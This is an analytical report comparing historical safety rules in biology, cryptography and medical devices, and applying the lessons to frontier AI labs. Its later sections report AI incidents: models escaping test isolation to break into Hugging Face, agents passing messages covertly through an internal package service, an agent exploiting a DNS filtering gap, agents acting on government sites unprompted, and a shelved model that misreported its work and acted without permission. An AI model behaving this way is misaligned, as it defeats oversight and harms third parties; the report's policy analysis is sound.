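The strongest argument for the binding rule is that Section 524B puts the same basic duties on competing companies. Under the 2014 guidance, a company that spent money on security could lose sales to a cheaper rival that did not. Companies may also face legal action after a device goes on sale. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects the new duties to enforcement under the False Claims Act, which the US government uses against companies that defraud it.

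The FDA updated its guidance in June 2025 to explain section 524B, and replaced it in February 2026. According to Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026), the new version mostly updated references to match the new quality rules for device makers. The detailed recommendations are still not binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026), but a maker that ignores them must find another way to meet the law.

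One recommendation is to use encryption expected to remain strong for as long as the device is in service. That is difficult in 2026, because an implant sold now may still be in use after NIST deprecates the common public-key methods. A maker could use the newer methods from the start or ensure that it can replace the old ones through a software update.

FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023) notes that section 524B does not appear to cover applications to test an experimental device on patients. The FDA recommends some security documents at that stage, but the legal requirement begins only when the maker applies to sell the device. By then, the maker may have finished most of the design.

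### Older devices in hospitals

Section 524B does not make companies submit new applications for devices already on sale. The maker of an older device must meet the security requirements only if it changes the device enough to need a new application. Congress preserved the FDA's existing powers over older devices, so the agency can still act when it finds a dangerous one.

*Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* repeats an estimate that 53 per cent of connected medical devices contain critical vulnerabilities, and says that health care staff struggle to track which devices they have. The estimate is second-hand and should be treated as rough, but examples of the problem are well documented. In 2019 the FDA warned about 11 flaws in IPnet, a networking program used in many medical devices. Some devices still used it although its original supplier no longer supported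 it.

Hospitals often cannot fix such a device because only the manufacturer can update it. They can put it on a separate network or replace it, but replacement is expensive and the old machine may still treat patients well. As with the internet's protocols, the new rule will take effect slowly as people replace what they already have.

### Approving AI changes in advance

Makers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which developers often improve by retraining the model on new data. If every significant improvement needs its own review, patients may be left with a worse version for months.

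In 2019 the FDA proposed reviewing a series of future changes together, and Congress gave the idea a clear legal basis in the same December 2022 law that created section 524B. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
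2. A protocol for each change, which covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and method of release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without another application. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that makers must follow the plan exactly when making changes.

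One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that watches patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA's example leaves out the figures, so these are invented:

1. The original software detects 90 per cent of emergencies. The plan requires a statistically significant fall in false alarms. It also requires the new version to detect more than 88 per cent of emergencies, even at the bottom of the test's 95 per cent confidence interval.
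2. The maker retrains the model and tests it on data from hospitals that did not supply the training data. False alarms fall from ten per patient per day to six, which is a significant improvement.
3. The new version detects 3,580 of 4,000 emergencies, or 89.5 per cent. The confidence interval runs from about 88.5 to 90.5 per cent, so it passes.
4. The maker records the results, updates the device's labelling, tells hospitals about the change and releases the new version.

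The size of the test affects whether a version can be released. If the new version had detected 895 of 1,000 emergencies, the rate would still be 89.5 per cent, but the interval would start at about 87.6 per cent, and the maker could not have released that version under the plan.

In the FDA's example, every new version is compared with the original software, which prevents small declines from adding up. If each version could instead be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could reduce detection from 90 per cent to 80 while passing every test. Similarly, a company that uses the device as the 510(k) comparison for a rival product must by law use the version the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the plan.

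A plan still requires a lot of trust in the maker, because the FDA approves the test but does not check each result before release. A maker could retrain the model repeatedly until one version passed by luck. If it tried 20 versions that were no better, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of appearing better, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. A good plan should therefore limit repeated attempts and specify when the maker needs fresh test data.

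### What a plan cannot cover

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. In the FDA's intensive care example, a retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This could be very useful, but the plan has no test for prediction, so the maker needs a new application before it can advertise the feature. Similarly, the maker of a skin-lesion program for doctors cannot use its plan to start selling a version directly to patients, who might misunderstand the results.

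A maker must use the approved method even when making an approved change. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The maker needs to file a new application, even though the FDA had already agreed to the change. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to seize it.

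The FDA Group, a private consulting firm, also considers a plan unsuitable for fixing safety problems or responding to recalls, for adding new patient populations, and for most changes that may need new clinical data. The FDA is willing to consider software that retrains and updates itself automatically, but suggests that makers set clear boundaries for what the software may change. It also asks whether makers can return a device to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

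## Which conditions separated success from failure

The FDA's advice on device security and the later law, section 524B, covered many of the same precautions and applied to the same companies. The main difference was that companies could ignore the advice and still sell their devices. Few other pairs of rules are this similar. The thirteen rules below differ in who set them, how early they were set, what could make people comply and how much money was at stake.

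| Rule | Who set it, and when | Point of control | Could others detect a breach? | Commercial stakes | Could the rule change? | Adopted / obeyed / lasted / danger real / prevented harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause on some recombinant DNA work | Biologists, 1974, before any practical use | None | Rarely | Low | Yes, after a conference | Yes / yes, as far as anyone knows / as long as planned / small / unclear |
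| Containment rules for recombinant DNA | NIH, 1976, before any products | Research grants | Rarely | Low, then high | Yes, and it often did | Yes / mostly / yes / mostly small / unclear |
| No edited babies yet | Summit committee, 2015, before any use | None of its own | Rarely | Low, but fame for the first | Yes, with no set procedure | Partly / no / no / yes / not in 2018 |
| No mirror life | Scientists, 2024, before it was possible | Public research funds | Partly | Low so far | Yes, on new evidence | Widely / so far / too early / disputed / untested |
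| Security for internet protocols | Engineers and browser makers, mostly after wide use | Browser warnings, for websites only | Yes | High | Yes | Unevenly / unevenly / yes / yes / probably, where in use |
| No wiretapping features in IETF standards | The IETF, 2000, as calls moved online | Publication as a standard | Yes | Moderate | Yes, by consensus | Yes / yes / yes / yes / partly |
| Open competitions for encryption standards | NIST, from 1997, before use | Federal approval | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes / yes / yes / yes / yes, by exposing weak designs |
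| Review of cryptography papers | The NSA and academics, 1981, before wide use | None | Yes | Low, then high | Yes | Partly / mostly / about a decade / less than feared / unclear |
| Clipper chip | US government, 1993, before most people encrypted calls | Its own purchases | Partly | High | Not easily | No / no / no / partly / no |
| Export limits on encryption | US government, before and during wide use | Export licences | Mostly | High | Yes | Yes / mostly / until 2000 / partly / it also caused harm |
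| Design controls for medical devices | FDA, 1996, late for the industry but early for each new device | Market access | Through company records | High | Yes | Yes / not measured / yes / yes / probably |
| Advice on device security | FDA, 2014 and 2016, after wide use | None | Rarely | High | Yes | Weakly / unclear / until a law replaced it / yes / unclear |
| Law on device security | Congress, 2022, late for the industry but early for each new device | Market access | Through applications | High | Yes, in its details | Yes / apparently / so far / yes / too early |

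Nobody knows how much harm most of these rules prevented, so this comparison relies mainly on whether people adopted, obeyed and kept them. This is a serious limitation, because people can obey a rule that does harm. Companies obeyed the export limits on encryption for years, which weakened security for ordinary customers.

### A point of control, or very little to give up

No single condition appears in every success and in none of the failures. The closest pattern is that people kept obeying a rule only if somebody could withhold something they needed, or if obeying was very little burden.

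Design controls require a lot of work from companies, but the FDA can keep a device off the market. The 1974 pause had no comparable enforcement, and it held for seven months partly because it restricted so little research. Grace notes that the scientists who proposed it kept the list of deferred experiments short in part to make others more likely to accept it. The Clipper chip had neither advantage, since it was expensive and nobody had to buy it.

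He Jiankui could hope to become famous by ignoring the 2015 position on edited babies. The case looks like an exception because almost every other biologist could follow the position without giving anything up. But when a single breach defeats a rule, what matters is how much the most tempted person would give up by following it, and an average across the field can be very misleading.

A point of control, such as a regulator's power to block sales, can make up for the high cost of a safety rule. Suppose a rule costs a company $2 million a year, and a company that breaks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and losing $50 million in sales. The expected loss from cheating is $5 million, so it is cheaper to obey. If competition then raises the cost of obeying to $8 million, the company does better by cheating, unless the chance of detection rises above 16 per cent. A company with no sales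 to lose would have no financial reason to obey even the $2 million rule.

This leaves out conscience and reputation, which clearly mattered in 1974. They may also explain why private companies followed the NIH's rules with no grants at risk, which is the hardest case for the combination to explain. Grace reports that these companies followed the rules more rigorously than most academic organisations did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. One incentive was probably the fear of lawsuits. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin described what could happen to scientists and institutions if their research hurt somebody. His talk frightened many participants and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Liability can therefore partly substitute for a point of control, although the evidence that companies complied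 comes largely from people in the field, and nobody was inspecting them.

Safety rules can fail even when a standards body approves them or they are easy to adopt. NIST's approval helped to spread AES, but it later also helped to spread Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with a probable backdoor. Some safeguards that were easy to adopt, such as unpredictable starting numbers for internet connections, went unused for years.

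### Conditions that help

**Detectable breaches.** Anyone can read a draft IETF standard, so a company could not quietly add a wiretapping feature to one. This made it easier for the IETF to keep refusing such features. But the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA have lasted for half a century, even though the agency had no inspectors and learned of violations from rumours and reporters. Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. NIST kept the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for six years after researchers pointed out its weakness, and the American scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan to edit human embryos did not make it public.

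**A small field may have helped some rules succeed.** The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the scientists at Asilomar could agree because there were so few of them. The NSA's review of papers supports this, since it worked only while cryptography was a small field. Design controls are a clear counterexample, because they apply to a large industry whose members mostly don't know one another. A small field seems to substitute for formal control. People who depend on each other for materials, jobs and good opinions can punish a colleague without any official power, but this stops working when outsiders can enter the field without their help.

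**A credible threat of legislation** helped in some cases but was not always needed. Local bans and bills in Congress gave biologists a good reason to accept the NIH's rules in 1976 and 1977. But the NSA's proposed law on cryptography had already failed when researchers began sending the agency their papers, and no law was close when biologists gave up their plans for mirror life. A threat also works only while people believe it. The bills on recombinant DNA had failed by 1980, and after that the NIH relied on its grants and on habit.

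**A way to revise the rule** matters when the rule depends on an estimate of danger, because the estimate can turn out to be wrong. The NIH's containment levels depended on such an estimate, and the NIH relaxed them as the evidence improved. Grace cites a count of nearly 30 changes to the NIH guidelines by 2010. Without these changes, scientists would have had to follow requirements that most of them thought pointless. The IETF's policy on wiretapping has needed no such changes because it depends mostly on a principle.

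People can use a revision procedure badly. The US government renewed DES in 1987 and again in 1993, although its short key was an obvious and growing problem. The 2017 revision of the rule on heritable editing weakened it and gave He Jiankui a position to cite in his defence.

### Conditions that do not separate the cases

Respected sponsors are the weakest of the nine proposed explanations, though they can get colleagues to listen to a proposal. Berg and Baltimore helped to organise both the Asilomar conference and the 2015 summit, and three national academies also backed the summit. If prestige were enough, the 2015 position should have been at least as strong as Asilomar's. Grace also mentions a failed attempt to use a process like Asilomar's for stem-cell research. Berg and Baltimore both think that such a conference works only when the disagreement is about science. People disagreed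 about stem cells mainly on ethical grounds, and eminent scientists cannot create agreement about values.

A specific, vivid hazard helps more to start a rule than to make it last. A tumour virus in a gut bacterium was easy to imagine, and it prompted action within a few years. In 2008 researchers showed that they could use a radio to make a defibrillator induce a dangerous heart rhythm. That hazard was also vivid, but Congress took another 14 years to require device security. Fairly abstract arguments about complexity and conflicting laws were enough for the IETF to refuse to design for wiretapping.

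The specificity of the rule itself seems to matter more. The rule against mirror life is specific, unlike the 2015 position on edited babies. The two kinds of clarity are easy to confuse because the 1974 pause had both.

Early timing was neither necessary nor sufficient for success, although it is the condition people mention most often. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), for example, contrasts early standards in telecommunications with expensive retrofitting in the governance of nanomaterials. The 2015 position on edited babies failed even though it came before anyone had a product to sell. Several successful rules came very late. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, when cars had been on sale for more than half a century, and the United States required belts in all new cars from 1968. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that seat belts have since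 saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

Seat belts could succeed late because a belt protects its wearer even if nobody else has one, and a regulator can require belts in new cars while the old ones wear out. Design controls and section 524B work the same way for medical devices. A secure internet protocol often helps its first users very little, so a late start does much more damage. Early timing therefore matters much more for networks than for separate products, where the main drawback of waiting is the harm people suffer in the meantime.

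### What earlier comparisons found

Four earlier studies compared several technologies, and each emphasised something different. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Loke looked for efforts by scientists or companies to manage risks to other people with little government involvement. Loke collected 20 possible cases, spent an hour or two on each and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it involved technology. The harm criterion counted half as much as the others. Seven cases scored well, but Loke dropped one for lack of information.

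The six that remained included Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign of 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. Loke judged these two the most successful. The others came from nanotechnology, synthetic biology, biology journals and companies that make DNA to order. Loke concluded that self-governance is more likely when the risk is salient, the government may step in, the field is small, and gatekeepers and respected scientists support it.

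Respected scientists and vivid risks appear much more important in Loke's study than in the thirteen cases above, mainly because Loke asked what makes such efforts more likely to occur, not what makes people obey a rule for decades. Loke also excluded government-imposed rules, so the study could not compare voluntary rules with binding ones.

Even so, some of Loke's evidence supports the view that a point of control matters. Four companies controlled 80 per cent of the market for made-to-order DNA, and their large pharmaceutical customers pressed them to screen orders. A big customer has some of the power of a regulator because it can take its business elsewhere. Szilard's effort succeeded after the National Academy of Sciences and the journals set up a system to hold back sensitive papers. When the US government later issued its own standard for screening DNA orders, it was weaker than both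 of the industry's standards.

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and drew out three themes: agreement on norms, cooperation between government and the private sector, and the advantage of having something physical to control. Nuclear weapons are the best example of that advantage. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired them. Governments could monitor fissile material, tests and missiles, even though they could not erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Encryption is mostly knowledge and software, and the US government failed to contain it.

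The thirteen cases only partly support this. The IETF's standards and NIST's ciphers are not physical either, yet both bodies have controlled what goes into them. Embryos and the clinics where doctors implant them are physical, but that did not prevent the births of gene-edited babies in 2018. Physical control seems to matter most when a rule has to stop people from getting something, and less when people want to build to a common standard and need its publisher's approval.

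Agreement on norms is harder to test. Vermeer argues that the government's handling of encryption worked while researchers accepted its security concerns and failed once they stopped. This fits the history, but commercial demand was growing at the same time, so restraint meant giving up more as agreement weakened. The argument also risks being circular if the main evidence for a consensus is that people followed the rule. To avoid this, a researcher would need to measure agreement before the rule faced any pressure.

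Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but avoided or delayed. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three of these cases:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research.
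- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety regulation in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the Covid-19 vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by other means.

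Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation supports them, which fits the thirteen cases well. Nuclear power is further evidence that a rule need not come before large investments to have an effect, since the industry was well established when regulation and public opposition grew around 1970. After that, plants in the United States became more expensive to build, partly because companies built fewer of them and had less chance to learn.

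These cases are weaker evidence that people resist temptation than one might infer from the sums involved. Korzekwa points out that much of the benefit would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how much any company or government gave up. Because the project focused on restraint, it also cannot show how often the same norms failed. Restraint can also do harm. Korzekwa thinks public support for the current nuclear safety rules is a serious mistake, and delaying a vaccine leads to deaths.

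In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger adds that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading. Innovation needs money, skilled people and a supportive legal system, while copying needs far less. The contrast between mirror life, which nobody can yet make, and CRISPR editing, which was already cheap in 2015, fits this argument.

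In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues instead looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, using newspapers, academic papers and government documents from the time. Their main cases were the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels, with shorter accounts of pesticides, building codes and seat belts. They emphasise early action, openness and independent checks on companies' claims.

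Tobacco is their strongest evidence for independent checks. Companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on each packet. A 1998 settlement committed the largest companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The Therac-25 supports the same lesson on a smaller scale, since hospitals relied on assurances from a manufacturer that had not found the fault. None of the nine conditions quite covers the possibility that a regulator may be able to detect a broken rule but not to tell whether a company's safety claims are true.

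The evidence for early action is more mixed, since seat belts came late and the California report by Bommasani and colleagues still counts them as a success. The internet is a better example, but Vermeer draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. Vermeer suggests that its early development may be a best case for governance led by the private sector, because the US government paid for the research and left engineers free to experiment. Bommasani and colleagues see a missed chance to build in security. Both are right about the facts, but Vermeer is judging how well the arrangement produced a useful technology, while Bommasani and colleagues are judging how well it prevented harm. Vermeer also acknowledges that the arrangement had drawbacks.

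### How far thirteen cases can take the argument

Nine conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, and thirteen cases can cover at most thirteen of them, so some conditions are likely to match the outcomes by coincidence. Suppose six rules succeeded, and 70 per cent of all rules have a condition that has no effect on success. The chance that all six successes have it is about 12 per cent. With nine such conditions, independent of each other, the chance that at least one appears in all six successes is about 68 per cent.

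The explanation that rules succeeded when there was either a point of control or a low burden of compliance is especially suspect, because it emerged only after simpler explanations had failed. Requiring only one of two conditions also makes the explanation easier to satisfy. If each condition were independently present in half of all cases, three-quarters of the cases would have at least one. There is also a risk of concluding that a rule's burden was low just because people followed it.

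The cases are not independent either. Berg and Baltimore appear in several of them, and so does the NSA. A US government body set or helped set the rule in eight of the thirteen. American law gives the FDA unusual power over devices and researchers unusual freedom to publish, so the same rule might work better or worse in other countries.

Hindsight also affects the scores. The fear of recombinant DNA is easy to call exaggerated now that thousands of laboratories have worked with it safely. Others could reasonably score several cases differently, particularly on whether the danger was real. A larger sample would help with some of these problems, but it would not remove the bias towards events that somebody recorded. Maas, who studied technological restraint in a research group at Cambridge, has compiled a long list of candidate cases, each with a subjective rating of how strong the restraint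 was.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that used nuclear history to think about AI. Several acknowledged that history does not show what would have happened otherwise and that the record may be biased. Hatz argues that such comparisons are still useful, partly because they can show what is unlikely to work. A small sample is also most useful for this purpose, because one clear counterexample can show that a condition is not necessary, while even a hundred successes that share a condition would not prove that it is. The case against relying on respected sponsors is therefore stronger than the case for a point of control.

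A better test would be to predict an outcome before it is known. If the combination of conditions is right, the norm against mirror life should hold as long as the work depends on public grants or offers little reward, and weaken once neither is true.

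## What the cases predict for frontier AI labs

Frontier AI consists partly of separate products, which rules can still govern if they come late, and partly of networks, where setting rules early matters much more.

In one sense, frontier AI's design phase is long over, because the technology is already widely used. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. But before releasing each new model, a lab can still change the training, add safeguards or abandon the model. Medical devices are the closest parallel, because design controls arrived when the industry was already established but applied to each new pump while it was still being designed. The protocols that connect models to other software are more like the internet's, which nobody could easily switch off once thousands of organisations had built on them.

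A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, the models got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. The models reached the internet through the same service. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. AI resembles recombinant DNA in this respect, since the NIH worried mainly about laboratory accidents.

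### What the labs have promised

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of norms for AI. One was that developers should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. Many eminent researchers signed the principles. But unlike the Berg letter, they did not say which work to avoid, so nobody could tell whether a particular project broke them. Nor could anyone withhold anything from a lab that ignored them.

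Safety frameworks are more specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists what they tend to include: when the company will test a model, who oversees the process, when the company will halt development because safeguards are not ready, and how it will update the framework. The company can usually make these updates by itself.

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). The April 2025 version has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company will not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees the decisions, but the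 company's leaders can reject the group's advice.

The 2025 version also said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. This is a realistic response to competition, but it lets the least careful lab lower the standard for the others.

The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI found signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached it in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. The launch did not break the framework, which required sufficient safeguards but left OpenAI to decide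 what was sufficient. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had prepared well or had set a low standard.

By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which it considered out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The NIH also revised its rules as it learned more, but unlike OpenAI, it had no product to sell.

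Some of these promises are now backed by law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them a way to comply. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets both laws. Unlike the company's own framework, this document depends on legal thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

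In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs concedes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wants Congress to replace this arrangement with mandatory national requirements.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence so far of what a lab will voluntarily give up for safety.

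| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. |
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped that run. |
| About 25 September | OpenAI announced a wider pause. |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. |
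| 1 October | The pause ended. |
| 18 November | OpenAI published its new rules for each stage of a model's development. |

The agent in the September incident was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's directory of site names, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools.

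OpenAI explained the pause in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026): "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. A false assumption in that argument was a good reason to stop, and this one was specific enough for the company to tell when it was false.

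OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days from the first stopped run. That delay matters in a fast-moving industry, but biologists waited seven months in 1974 and 1975, and OpenAI chose when to resume. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company had planned to release the model within weeks. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves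 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

These faults would also have annoyed customers, since a company that pays an agent to edit its files does not want false reports about the edits. Safety and profit therefore favored roughly the same decision. The loss was also temporary, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that only the safety staff wanted to withhold.

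Nobody could have punished OpenAI for carrying on by taking away its funding or materials, but the company did face outside pressure. Condon mentions that lawmakers and technical experts demanded a slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also mentions warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees. Fear of lawsuits and of losing colleagues' respect also helped make biologists comply.

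Anthropic drew a different conclusion, saying in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that could make a long halt more expensive, because shareholders would see the lost revenue in every quarterly report.

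### Agreeing with competitors

There are only a few leading labs, which should help them agree. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

The biologists' pause raised no question of competition law because universities were not selling recombinant DNA, whereas AI labs sell competing products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to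 wait for an exemption.

The suit gives company lawyers a reason to object to any joint limit, whatever the courts decide. They will probably worry less about a shared technical standard, since competitors have written standards together at the IETF for decades. An agreement on how to monitor a model looks much more like one of those standards than an agreement to sell less capable models does. The government could also avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself.

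OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the labs and government measures to change their incentives. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing certain capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check. A similar gap made the 2015 position on edited babies hard to apply.

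Even a complete agreement among today's leading labs might not last. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones that anybody can download, to approach the abilities of today's best. The NSA's review of cryptography papers stopped working when too many people entered the field, and AI has far more money to attract newcomers than cryptography had.

### Who can say no to a lab

In June 2026 the US government showed that it has strong control over the release of frontier models. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework, which the order said was not a licence, under which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI also limited its first release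 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name.

This is much stronger than a fine, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab's best models earn $100 million a month in profit. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the lab would earn back in about seven hours. Losing the models for 19 days, as Anthropic did, would cost about $63 million. The fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it would not persuade the company to delay a valuable release.

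The FDA publishes what a company must show, but according to The Information, the Trump administration was still refusing in early November 2026 to release information on its framework for testing AI. Labs cannot design for a test they do not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether an objection concerns safety, trade or politics. The officials in charge may also want little restraint. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

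Controls on releases also don't cover training or use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between the stages. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Research can also involve larger experiments than any customer would run, such as OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

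Employees then try the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The government's 30 days of access may come after all of this internal use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests closing the gap by requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. OpenAI currently writes and judges its own documents, but under the FDA's change control plans, the maker and the regulator agree on the pass marks before the maker sees the results.

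### What outsiders can see

People outside a lab can notice some failures. Hugging Face was the victim in July, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published their own investigations. In September Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, though it had disclosed that its agents found developer keys for the department's data. It also disclosed that agents had posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

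This record of disclosure is better than that of the 1977 insulin race, when university researchers concealed their use of an uncertified plasmid. But the incidents that outsiders saw all involved other people's computers. Website owners would not notice if a lab skipped a test or quietly switched off its monitoring to save money.

OpenAI's newer rules should at least be easier to audit. The company trains frontier models without internet access, uses teams of its strongest models to look for gaps in the barriers, and has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could test each of these in an afternoon. California's legislature passed bills in 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and to designate independent bodies that can assess AI risks. OpenAI endorsed both, and Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led the company to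 back some bills it had previously declined to support.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI agents to tools such as calendars, databases and email. Before then, developers might have had to build a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool, or 10,000 connections for 10 agents and 1,000 tools. With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

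The protocol spread fast. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. By February 2026, about fifteen months after the protocol's launch, a survey cited by Bucknall and colleagues had found more than 70,000 likely MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach that many host computers.

Security came later, as it did for the internet. In March 2025 MCP added optional access control for servers, using a common system called OAuth. It initially relied on "dynamic client registration", in which a program registers with a server it has not used before and the server immediately assigns it an identity. After a user approves access, the server sends a short-lived code to the program's address. If the server handles registration badly, an attacker may be able to get that code and enter the user's account.

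A later study tested real servers that used this kind of access control and found a registration flaw in 96.6 per cent of them. The figure excludes servers with no access control, and the flaws had not necessarily been exploited. Still, nearly everyone got the method wrong, which makes it a bad method. Its designers had left a difficult job to people who often lacked the expertise for it.

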